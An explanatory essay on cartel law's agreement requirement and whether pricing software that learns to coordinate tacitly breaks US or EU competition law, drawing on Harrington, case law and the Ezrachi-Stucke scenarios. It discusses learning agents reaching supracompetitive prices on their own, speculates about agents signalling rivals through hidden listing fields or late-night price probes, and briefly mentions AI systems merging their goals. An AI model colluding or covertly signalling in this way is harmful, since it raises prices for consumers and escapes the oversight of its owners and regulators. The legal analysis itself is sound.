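# Cartel law's agreement requirement and tacit coordination among AI agents

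## What cartel law forbids and what it leaves alone

Cartel law is the part of competition law (which Americans call antitrust) that forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Its usual target is a group of managers who meet, settle on a price and promise one another to keep to it. Cartel law mostly allows firms to arrive at high prices without any meeting or promise, by watching what their rivals charge and anticipating how those rivals will respond. Lawyers argued over this distinction long before computers set prices, and the argument has revived now that firms delegate pricing to software that learns.

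In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), the economist Joseph Harrington illustrates the problem with two online sellers of identical goods, such as books. Shoppers can easily compare prices, so margins are thin. The manager of one firm buys a learning agent, which is software that sets prices, records the resulting profit, and adjusts its own pricing rule to increase profit. She doesn't understand how it works and can't predict which rule it will settle on. Unaware of this, the rival's manager also buys a learning agent, possibly a different one. Profits dip a little while both agents experiment. Then prices climb, level off, and stay well above where they started. Both managers are pleased and keep the software. Nobody at either firm has spoken to anybody at the other, and the agents have had access only to prices, sales and other ordinary market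 data.

Customers now pay a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than they would pay if the firms did not coordinate. Anyone who wanted to sue would have to say who broke which law. The managers chose the software but not the prices. The firms are the agents' principals, the parties on whose behalf the agents act, but they have not dealt with each other. Harrington assumes that learning agents can reach such an outcome and asks how the law treats it. The answer depends almost entirely on the word "agreement".

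### The statutes and the word "agreement"

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, governs cartels in the United States. It outlaws "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. Customers can also bring civil suits, which have produced much of the case law.

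The Supreme Court held in 1911 that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains trade to some degree. A firm that has promised its stock to one buyer, for example, cannot sell it to another. Courts also treat the three terms "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" as a single requirement of "agreement", a word that does not appear in Section 1. A plaintiff therefore has to show that there was an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

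The European rule has broader wording. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "all agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. An undertaking is, roughly, a business. The article's first example is direct or indirect price fixing. A concerted practice is coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU courts have had to decide case by case how much contact between firms this takes.

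The classic American definition of an agreement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Tobacco Co. et al. v. United States* (1946), which required the parties to have had a "unity of purpose or a common design and understanding ...". In *Monsanto* (1984), the same court spoke of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". EU judges have used "joint intention" and "concurrence of wills". An agreement need not be in writing or, strictly, even in words. Under *American Tobacco*, a jury can find a conspiracy in a course of dealings as well as in an exchange of words.

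Harrington observes that all these phrases describe a mental state, namely a mutual understanding among firms that they will restrict competition. Read literally, they would cover much conduct that American courts permit. Suppose the owners of two petrol stations on opposite corners have each learned over the years that the other will match a price rise. They have a mutual understanding, but their conduct is lawful if they reached it only by watching each other's signs. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote in *Aircraft Check Services v. Verizon Wireless* (2015), which lawyers usually call the *Text Messaging* case, that "[c]ollusion is illegal only when based on agreement." A mutual understanding is therefore not enough to make conduct illegal, and courts also consider how the firms reached it.

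### Why liability attaches to communication

Economists define collusion without reference to law, and their definition covers conduct that the courts leave out. On Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping to a supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. For example, a firm might charge a high price as long as every other firm does, and drop to the competitive price once any of them undercuts. If all firms follow this rule, prices start high and stay high.

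The definition concerns firms' strategies, so high prices alone do not meet it. A government price floor, for example, can raise prices above the competitive level without any collusion. The distinguishing feature of collusion is a causal link between what a firm does today and what its rivals do tomorrow. Harrington compares it to a contract that no court will enforce. The firms must enforce it themselves, with a penalty severe enough to outweigh the profit from undercutting. The penalty must also be credible, meaning that the firms would want to carry it out if a rival undercut them.

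In a textbook cartel, managers communicate, which leads them to adopt collusive strategies, and those strategies produce supracompetitive prices. American law attaches liability to the communication. The strategies themselves are lawful, and so are the prices, at least under federal law; some other jurisdictions prohibit excessive prices, and some US states restrict price rises under "price gouging" statutes. Two firms can therefore lawfully hold the same price for ten years only by watching each other, while firms that agree on a price break the law even if they fail to stick to it, because under a rule that goes back to the 1940s, prices are fixed when the firms agree on them.

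Defenders of this arrangement accept that silent coordination harms customers, who pay the same high price either way, but argue that it is too hard to prove. A court would have to infer a manager's collusive strategy from prices, which are ambiguous. Suppose that whenever one of two petrol stations raises its price, the other soon follows. The first rise may be an invitation to collude and the second an acceptance, or the wholesale price of petrol may have gone up and both stations passed it on, as competitors would. Harrington doubts that economists, with the data they have, can usually tell the two apart confidently enough to justify a conviction. If courts convicted firms on such evidence anyway, firms would not know in advance whether their pricing was legal, and a rule that firms cannot predict deters badly. Judge Stephen Breyer also argued that a court could hardly order a firm to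 ignore its competitors' likely reactions. By contrast, a court can find evidence of an email or a meeting, and managers know to avoid both.

The strength of this practical argument for the rule depends on facts about human managers. Software differs in at least one way, because an investigator can in principle examine a program's pricing rule directly.

### How courts infer an agreement

Conspirators seldom leave a signed plan, so plaintiffs usually begin with parallel conduct, meaning that competitors did much the same thing at around the same time. The *Text Messaging* case shows the limits of such evidence. In 2005 American mobile carriers commonly charged 5 cents per text message, and sometimes as little as 2. By late 2008 all four defendants had raised the price to 20 cents, in ten steps. An executive at one of them, AT&T, had told the president of their trade association that "we all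 try not to surprise each other". Judge Richard Posner's court nevertheless ruled for the carriers without a trial. AT&T had waited months after a rise by Sprint to see whether the public would object. T-Mobile had stayed 5 cents below Sprint for most of the period, and the price rises did not closely follow the association's meetings. The evidence was as consistent with four firms watching one another as with an agreement.

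Posner's opinion also reviews economic evidence that might seem to point to a cartel, such as market shares that never change and a sudden surge of competition on everything except price. Firms that coordinate silently would produce the same evidence, so it can't distinguish a cartel from silent coordination, although its absence counts against both.

For this reason courts require "plus factors", facts beyond parallel conduct from which they may infer an agreement. The most recent appellate statement of the doctrine in a pricing-software case is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), which identifies at least three types:

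- a motive to enter a price-fixing conspiracy;
- action against the firm's own interest, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market;
- evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that the firms exchanged assurances or otherwise adopted a common plan.

The list is not exhaustive. In an oligopoly, a market with few sellers and interchangeable products, motive and action against interest tend to be weak evidence of an agreement. Every seller would like higher prices and hesitates to cut its own because the others will see the cut and match it. The Third Circuit acknowledges that proving these two things may prove only that the market is an oligopoly. Some actions against interest are stronger evidence, and the court thought the casino-hotels in its case might have supplied an example. Otherwise, proof of an agreement depends mainly on evidence that the firms communicated.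 Harrington reviewed the case law and found that almost every successful attempt to show an agreement included evidence of an overt act of communication.

The two booksellers would be a pure case of the difficulty. They have a motive, and neither undercuts the other even though a lower price would bring in sales, but a search of their files would find no exchange of assurances.

Competitors can also coordinate through someone else. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the hub is a common party, typically a supplier, purchaser or agent, and the spokes are the competitors who deal with it. Those dealings alone prove little, because rivals often share suppliers. To treat the arrangement as a cartel, a court must also find a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. A vendor whose pricing software serves most of the hotels in a town is an obvious candidate for a hub, and disputes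 about pricing software have largely been about whether there is a rim.

Once a plaintiff proves an agreement, the court must decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," which means they study the market and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits the defendants can show. But agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up markets are illegal per se. Courts conclusively presume them unreasonable and do not consider whether the price was fair. In Europe, Article 101(3) allows an exemption for an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions, and does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

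The per se rule is harsh, but it applies only to agreements, so it does not help a plaintiff who cannot show one, however high the price. Prosecutors have not asked for different categories when software sets the price. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of enforcement, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the US Justice Department was still insisting that the old rules of the Sherman Act cover pricing algorithms and other new tools as fully as anything else.

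### A game with two prices

Harrington uses an example to explain how high prices can last among firms that have made no promises to each other. Two firms, A and B, each choose either a low price or a high one. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **A prices high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

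If the firms compete only once, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns more by pricing low whatever the other does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if its rival prices low, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival prices high. Both therefore price low and earn 2, although each would have earned 4 if both had priced high.

Now let them set prices again and again, with no known last period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Suppose that each firm prices high as long as both have always done so, and after any undercutting prices low for ever. A firm that keeps to the high price earns

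4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts earns 6 once and 2 in every period afterwards:

6 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 6 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A firm has no reason to undercut if it values a dollar of next period's profit at 50 cents or more today.

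Punishment need not last for ever. Undercutting gains a firm 2 today (6 instead of 4) and costs it 2 in each period of punishment (2 instead of 4). If the punishment lasts n periods and the firms then return to the high price, the high price holds when

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

With one period of punishment, the condition is δ ≥ 1, which no agent that discounts the future can meet. With two periods it is δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. Three periods lower the threshold to about 0.54, and longer punishments bring it toward 1/2. Harrington writes that a one-period punishment rule is a firm's best reply to itself if the agent gives enough weight to future profits. That is true of many markets but not of the one in his table. If undercutting earned 5 instead of 6, the gain would shrink to 1, and one period of punishment would be enough for any δ of at least 1/2.

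The threats in these rules are credible. When a rival is about to price low, pricing low is also the best reply, so a firm loses nothing by punishing it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's previous move, can lack this credibility. Under that rule, one act of undercutting makes each firm alternate between earning 6 and earning 1 forever. With these profits, a firm whose δ is above 2/3 would rather forgive the undercutting than start the alternation, and a rival that knew this could undercut without expecting punishment.

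These thresholds are low for real markets. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a firm that reprices daily has a δ of about 0.9997. Faster repricing also shortens the time an undercutter can earn 6 before rivals respond, and the Third Circuit was concerned that real-time monitoring helps cartels police their members. Software can also make collusion harder to sustain. The court cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay a lot. In the game, this corresponds to raising the payoff from undercutting above 6. If it rises to 7, permanent punishment sustains collusion only if δ is at least 0.6.

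The derivation does not require the firms to communicate. Each firm needs to know its own profits, see its rival's past prices, and care enough about the future. A promise would not change any of the numbers. The derivation does not explain how the firms come to follow such rules rather than both pricing low in every period, which is also stable at any value of δ. A firm that raises its price alone earns 1 instead of 2 until the other follows, and it cannot be sure that the other will. Human cartels solve this problem by talking to agree on a price and a date, and courts later look for evidence of that talk. If two learning agents can reach the same result by trial and error, without communicating, a plaintiff will have little evidence beyond parallel prices.

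Pricing agents of this kind remain two agents, with two owners and two sets of profits. In a value handshake, a proposed kind of bargain, two advanced AI systems would instead merge into, or jointly build, one system that pursues a weighted mix of both sets of goals. That system would act for both, so no separate rivals would remain to reward or punish each other. It is not obvious whether a law built around agreements between competitors would treat the bargain as an agreement, a merger, or something it doesn't cover.

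## Cases in which people or a shared software vendor supplied the agreement

Courts and competition authorities have dealt with several proven or alleged cartels that relied on pricing software. In the earliest cases, competitors agreed on prices themselves and used software to carry out the agreement. In later cases, the competitors may never have discussed prices with one another, and the dispute is about whether their dealings with a shared vendor amount to an agreement. None of the cases involved agents like the two booksellers', which have different owners and learn separately. But the cases show how little direct contact between competitors an agreement can require.

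### Posters on Amazon

David Topkins was a director at a company in Emeryville, California, that sold posters and framed art online. The company sold through Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers list goods and set their own prices. Like some of its rivals, it used commercially available repricing software, which collects competitors' prices for a product and sets the seller's price by a rule the seller has chosen.

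The Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), which opened *United States v. Topkins*, describes a conspiracy that lasted from about September 2013 to about January 2014. Topkins and people at other firms discussed the prices of certain posters and agreed to raise and stabilize them. To do this, they agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms, and Topkins wrote code instructing his firm's software to price accordingly. They continued to exchange information on prices and sales to enforce the agreement and to check that the algorithms were working.

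Topkins pleaded guilty on April 30, 2015. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) put the affected sales at $575,000. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 6 to 12 months in prison and a fine of $20,000 to $28,750, based on 1 to 5 percent of those sales with a floor of $20,000. Prosecutors promised to recommend the minimum fine, which Topkins had agreed to pay, and to ask for a lighter sentence if he gave substantial help with the wider investigation. A year later, the court had not set a date for sentencing. The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Request to Reschedule Status Hearing* (2016) explained that prosecutors could not judge the value of his help until the investigation was over.

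This was the Department of Justice's first criminal case against a conspiracy aimed at online commerce. In the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, Bill Baer, the head of the Antitrust Division, promised to treat complex pricing algorithms no differently from a smoke-filled room. But the algorithms did not make the case legally difficult. Prosecutors had to show that a conspiracy existed, that Topkins knowingly joined it, and that it affected interstate commerce. The conversations and the agreement established the conspiracy, and the offense would have been the same if the conspirators had typed in every price by hand. Without the conversations, prosecutors could have shown only that the sellers' software reacted to one another's prices, as repricing software is designed to do. *Topkins* therefore offers little guidance on agents whose owners never agreed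 on anything.

### Trod's ignore list

The same investigation led to Trod Limited, a retailer in Birmingham, England, that sold posters on Amazon under names such as Buy 4 Less. In August 2016, Trod pleaded guilty to fixing prices over the same months as Topkins. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), it accepted that it had sold at least $175,000 of the affected posters to American customers, and it agreed to pay a $50,000 fine in five instalments. Its part owner, Daniel Aston, remained a fugitive until his arrest in Spain in May 2018, and he pleaded guilty in January 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* (2019), the court sentenced him to six months in custody, with credit for the more than five months he had already spent in Spanish detention.

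Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted against Trod over its arrangement with GB eye, a Sheffield poster company, on Amazon's UK site. The CMA's *Case 50223* (2016) reproduces many of the emails, which show what the people did themselves and what they left to the software.

GB eye supplied Trod with posters and, from about March 2010, also competed with it on Amazon. Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. In March 2011, after talking to Trod, a GB eye employee began competing less aggressively on price, and GB eye's Monday orders fell from 416 to 231 in a week. The two companies then settled on an arrangement less costly to GB eye, in which neither would undercut the other as long as no other seller was cheaper. The employee told his colleagues that Trod "have agreed not to undercut us on Amazon and I have agreed to reciprocate".

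GB eye first adjusted its prices by hand, starting with 30 products. It raised some prices, but Trod's repricing software still undercut them. Trod's manager found that the software had not saved GB eye on its "ignore list", the list of sellers it was set not to undercut. About two weeks later, he accused GB eye of failing to raise its own prices and threatened to take it off the list and go back to selling GB eye's posters at a loss.

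In mid-April GB eye began using its own repricing software, from a different vendor. The software normally priced 25 pence below the cheapest competitor, subject to a minimum, but GB eye added a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest. If a third seller charged less than Trod, GB eye could undercut both without breaking the deal. On the day the software went live, the employee reported that GB eye's price matched Trod's on 99 percent of its listings.

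The software still needed supervision. In September 2012 Trod's manager saw GB eye undercutting him on nearly all posters and guessed that its software had broken. He took GB eye off the ignore list and asked to be told when the problem was fixed. The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015, when GB eye applied for leniency. The CMA granted GB eye immunity and fined Trod £163,371.

The threat to sell at a loss is the kind of punishment that sustains high prices in Harrington's two-firm game. People used the emails to choose the pricing rule, and later to find out whether a low price was a betrayal or a software fault. Two learning agents would have to arrive at something like "match this seller and undercut the rest" from market data alone, and then recover from software faults without being able to ask each other whether a low price was deliberate.

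### When the vendor sends the message or holds the data

Competitors can also coordinate through a vendor without emailing one another. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *Eturas* (2016), a case about an online booking system that travel agencies in Lithuania shared. In 2009 the system's administrator sent the agencies a message through the system's mailbox announcing a limit on discounts. The administrator then changed the software so that agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer more than 3 percent off. The Lithuanian competition authority treated the agencies as members of a cartel, without relying on any conversation among them. Some agencies answered that they had never read the message.

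The court held that an authority may presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice, the EU category for coordination short of an agreement, if the agency knew the message's content. An agency could rebut the presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the limit or reported it to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving larger discounts. Because of the presumption of innocence, the authority could not infer knowledge from the sending of the message alone. It needed other objective and consistent signs that an agency had read it.

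An agency could therefore break EU law by reading a message, staying silent and continuing as before. This involves much less contact than Trod and GB eye had, but the breach still requires a message and someone who knows its contents.

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. They alleged that RealPage used non-public lease information that competing landlords sent it to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to calculate current rents, and the company may train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices, and accept a court-appointed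 monitor.

RealPage admitted no liability, and a settlement sets no precedent, but the terms indicate what the government considered harmful. Landlords may keep using pricing software, even the same software, as long as it does not use one another's current confidential data or tie their prices together. Harrington's two booksellers would satisfy the restrictions on data, since their agents share no private information.

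### Two appeals about the same vendor

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued over Cendyn's revenue-management software. Trial courts dismissed both suits. One appeals court upheld one dismissal in 2025 and another court reversed the other in 2026, but the two appeals courts addressed different questions.

Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) explains that the Las Vegas plaintiffs first alleged a "horizontal" conspiracy, in which the hotels agreed with one another to charge what the software recommended. Such an agreement would be illegal per se. The plaintiffs argued in the alternative that the "vertical" agreements, meaning each hotel's separate license with Cendyn, unreasonably restrained trade under the rule of reason. The trial court rejected both claims. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic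 Pricing* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs dropped the horizontal claim on appeal and relied entirely on the licenses.

On August 15, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The court held that Section 1 requires a causal link between the challenged agreement and a restraint on competition, and that neither the terms of the licenses nor their operation restrained competition in hotel rooms. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) quotes the court's worry that the plaintiffs' rule would have required a court to examine an arrangement under the rule of reason any time several competitors hired the same service provider and prices then rose.

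The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on April 20, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), the plaintiffs had asked the justices whether agreements between competing firms and a common pricing vendor are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. That question remains open outside the Ninth Circuit, because declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision.

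The Atlantic City plaintiffs pursued the claim the Las Vegas plaintiffs had abandoned. They alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and an agreement among the casino-hotels as the rim. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the trial court's dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi*.

| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeals court** | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
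| **Agreement at issue on appeal** | Each hotel's own license with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels, through Cendyn |
| **Legal theory** | The licenses together raised prices (rule of reason) | Competitors fixed prices (illegal per se) |
| **Hub-and-spoke claim** | Trial court dismissed it; plaintiffs dropped it on appeal | Trial court dismissed it; appeals court revived it |
| **Result** | Suit over | Suit returns to the trial court |

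Baker McKenzie predicted after *Gibson* that appeals courts might split over the parallel use of pricing algorithms. The two appellate decisions differ in tone, but a later court could follow both by holding that a hotel's license with a software company is not itself a restraint, and that a group of hotels can nonetheless use such licenses to carry out an agreement among themselves. The two trial courts, however, disagreed with the Third Circuit on the question of a horizontal agreement. The New Jersey judge found the Atlantic City complaint much like the Las Vegas one and relied on the Nevada court's reasons for rejecting such an agreement.

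### What the Atlantic City guests allege

The Third Circuit decided only whether the complaint could proceed. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. The plaintiffs have not yet proved any of the allegations below, and the judges stressed that they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works.

According to the plaintiffs, Cendyn's Rainmaker software connects directly to each casino-hotel's computer system and continuously receives its current, non-public prices and occupancy. The algorithm analyzes these together with the same kind of data from the hotel's competitors. Several times a day, it produces an "optimal" room rate for each hotel and uploads it automatically. A hotel can change the rate only through an override meant for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scores each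 hotel on how often it uses the override. The hotels accept the recommendations 90 percent of the time.

The plaintiffs argue that competition does not explain how prices moved. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was an exception, with no clear trend in its prices and mostly rising occupancy.

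The Third Circuit accepted that the hotels' continuous use of Rainmaker and the joint movement of prices and occupancy together amounted to parallel conduct. It then considered the plus factors.

To show motive, the plaintiffs cited years of heavy debt and weak cash flow after the 2008 recession, in a concentrated market that new competitors could not easily enter. Such evidence is weak on its own in an oligopoly.

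The evidence that the hotels acted against their own interest was stronger because they were casino-hotels. A casino-hotel also earns money from guests who gamble, so an empty room costs it more than it would cost an ordinary hotel. Atlantic City's casinos had long used cheap rooms to attract gamblers. When occupancy fell, at least one of them should have cut its rates, unless it was confident that the others would keep theirs high. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

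That last remark seems too strong. The court's footnote cites figures from New Jersey's casino regulator showing that gambling's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 percent to about 55 percent between the 2017 and 2019 reports, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. Higher room rates would account for some of this change. But if gambling had also become less important for other reasons, each hotel had less to gain from filling its rooms and may have had reason to raise its rates on its own. The evidence at trial may show which explanation is right.

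As signs of a traditional conspiracy, the plaintiffs cited the exchange of data through the software, a sudden change in long-standing business practice, and industry events where hotel managers could meet. They also cited a former Cendyn vice president, who had urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition, and discussions Cendyn had led among industry executives about how to avoid price wars. The plaintiffs say Cendyn also told the hotels that if all of them adopted the software, they would benefit from one another's current data and could charge significantly higher prices than if each priced alone.

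### How the court found a possible rim

The trial judge had given several reasons for finding no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had signed up at different times over fourteen years, which is unusual for conspirators. They kept the final say over their prices. The plaintiffs had not shown that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data or passed confidential information between them.

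The Third Circuit answered the point about timing by looking at when the hotels used the software, not when they bought it. The plaintiffs claimed that all the hotels were using Rainmaker by mid-2018 and priced together from then on. Software that learns from new data can also become more useful for collusion as more competitors join. On the hotels' right to override the software's recommendations, the court applied the old rule that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always comply. It added that a claim might well fail if the hotels routinely departed from the recommendations, but these hotels followed them nine times out of ten.

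The court thought the trial judge had demanded too much detail about the pooling of data too early in the case, because outsiders cannot explain how a company's proprietary software works before they have had a chance to demand its documents. At this stage, it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that every hotel's non-public data went into the software and that each hotel received a price recommendation based on that data.

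Under this theory, shared knowledge connects the hotels to one another. The plaintiffs allege that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on its competitors' confidential data, and that the competitors knew this too. Each could then follow the recommendations, believing that the others would not undercut it. The court wrote that AI software can let competitors coordinate prices and share information "without ever communicating with each other".

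In context, that sentence describes competitors who send their secrets to a common intermediary and know that the others are doing the same, though read alone it might seem to cover independent learning agents as well. The *Eturas* judgment also depended on what each agency knew about a common plan. The American plaintiffs allege more than the EU court required, however, because they say the hotels actively handed over confidential data and then adopted the resulting prices.

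### Spreadsheets and "a guy named Bob"

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization that supported the hotels, warned the court that this reasoning could treat the use of ordinary business tools as a cartel. It asked whether petrol stations break the law if they all use Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. Retailers often buy surveys from the same market research firm, and manufacturers may plan production with the same forecasting program, so they would also be at risk if using a common tool were enough to establish an agreement.

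The Third Circuit called the warning "well taken" but thought the examples left out most of the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that Rainmaker uses confidential information collected from competing firms to advise each of them, and that it gives each firm reason to believe the others will hold their prices. A spreadsheet does neither. The plaintiffs also allege that Rainmaker works as a single decision-maker for most of the market. The court's reasoning does not apply to firms that use identical tools separately to compete with one another.

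The answer resolves the spreadsheet example but not the harder cases between a spreadsheet and Rainmaker. One vendor might pool its clients' data, but the clients might reject half of its recommendations. Another might serve every hotel in a town while using only published prices. The court did not say how much compliance with the recommendations is enough, or whether shared software could ever support a rim, meaning an agreement among the competing clients, if they shared no confidential data through it.

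The court borrowed a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in a 2017 speech as acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Under this test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell each of them what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The court wrote that calling the hub "Rainmaker" instead of "Bob" did not make the inference of collusion any less plausible.

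The test is useful because it replaces unfamiliar software with human conduct that courts already understand. It also gives a fairly clear answer about the two booksellers. Each has a separate Bob, who reads the rival's published prices, keeps his employer's records to himself, and decides what to charge. American law permits a human employee to do that, even if he has learned that the rival will follow a price rise.

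The agreement requirement does not settle whether the law should allow software to coordinate tacitly on a much larger scale. The Third Circuit agreed with researchers who doubt that existing antitrust law is fully equipped for future technology, but it did not need to address the question further.

### Criminal liability, and what independent agents lack

Some states have passed statutes on pricing algorithms, but Morrison Foerster reported that the Justice Department holds that the Sherman Act's existing rules already cover such tools. Executives who agree to fix prices through AI software therefore face the same prison terms as those who agree in person.

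This position does not reduce what prosecutors have to prove. At a trial in *Topkins*, they would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a conspiracy existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it. That is a far heavier burden than the one the Atlantic City plaintiffs have met so far, and a prosecutor with the same complaint and no better evidence would have a weak case. The Third Circuit noted that the plaintiffs will have to develop their facts further at the next stage.

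In every case that has led to a penalty, a settlement or a ruling for the plaintiffs, something other than the market linked the competitors, or allegedly did. Topkins and Trod talked to their rivals, the Lithuanian agencies received a common message, and the landlords and casino-hotels allegedly sent confidential data to a common vendor. In each case people also knew about the link, or were accused of knowing about it, whereas Harrington's booksellers have no such link.

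## The view that coordination by independent learning agents is lawful today

Harrington concludes that the two booksellers have not violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even though their customers pay what a cartel would charge. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, by the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, divides a range of cases into four scenarios. Cartel law becomes harder to apply as people arrange less of the coordination themselves, and the booksellers' case is at the far end of that range.

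### Four scenarios

In the "messenger" scenario, people agree on a cartel and use software to run it, as Topkins and Trod did. The agreement is illegal per se, and the software is only evidence of its scope.

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, many competitors let one vendor's algorithm set their prices, as the casino-hotels allegedly did with Cendyn's. Evidence of intent matters more here, because it can show whether the firms signed up in order to raise prices together.

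The "predictable agent" scenario involves no agreement. Each firm designs its own software to follow price rises and punish price cuts, knowing that its rivals will probably do the same. People still choose the strategy, so design documents and emails may reveal their intent. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair practices and doesn't require an agreement. But the FTC lost two earlier cases of this type, *Boise Cascade* and *Ethyl*. Under the *Ethyl* standard, the FTC would have to show either that the firms agreed to use something that makes coordination easier, or that their conduct was oppressive, for example because they had an anticompetitive purpose or no independent business reason for it. A firm that buys pricing software can usually give such a reason.

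In the last scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke first called the "autonomous machine" and later the "digital eye", firms give their software a goal such as maximum profit, and the software learns by experiment that coordination is profitable. The designers may foresee coordination as a possible result, but they can't predict when it will happen or how long it will last. The booksellers' agents are an example of this scenario.

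| Scenario | Evidence of an agreement | Role of intent | Liability, according to Ezrachi and Stucke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messenger** | Strong | Limited | Illegal per se |
| **Hub and spoke** | Mixed | Clarifies the purpose and likely effect of the contracts | Per se or rule of reason |
| **Predictable agent** | None | Shows motive and awareness | Possible under Section 5 of the FTC Act, or the EU rule against abuse of dominance |
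| **Digital eye** | None | No evidence of intent | Unclear |

Writers draw the line between the last two scenarios in different places. Ogilvie-Thompson, in *Slaying the Pricing Hydra*, counts software as a predictable agent even if its owner told it only to maximize profit and protect market share. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that Article 101 can already deal with every scenario except the digital eye. But her main example of a predictable agent is *Eturas*, in which the travel agencies had all been sent a message about the discount limit. That case does not help an authority whose suspects designed their software separately and received no message.

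### Coordination through prices alone

Harrington's argument begins with the lack of communication. The agents receive only ordinary market data and post only prices, so any communication between them would have to be through those prices. The overt act that American courts look for is therefore missing.

This part of the argument is strong, but it depends on the agents having no other way to communicate. Ezrachi and Stucke describe a case from the early 1990s in which the US government accused several airlines of negotiating fares through the computer system that distributed them to travel agents. The airlines attached first and last ticket dates to their fares. According to the government, an airline could use these dates to propose a fare increase at almost no cost, then watch the responses. The exchanges sometimes lasted weeks, until every airline had filed the same fare with the same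 first ticket date. Travel agents could not see some of the codes. The settlement prohibited most uses of the dates.

A learning agent might find a similar use for a neglected field in an online listing. Harrington accepts that agents would break the law if they coordinated through arbitrary messages with no role in competition. Prices can also come close to being messages. Suppose an agent raises a price for one second at three in the morning, when nobody is shopping, only to see whether its rival copies the move. The price is a real offer because a customer could in theory buy at it, but in practice only the rival will see it. A court might reasonably compare it to the airlines' ticket dates.

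Harrington acknowledges that courts could also change the evidence they require. He therefore further supports his conclusion by arguing that the firms do not meet the definition of an agreement, whatever evidence a court will consider.

### What the managers know

Harrington assumes that each manager chose her software agent independently and did not foresee that it would coordinate with a rival's. He argues that even if she later learns that the rival also uses one, the managers share no understanding that they will limit competition.

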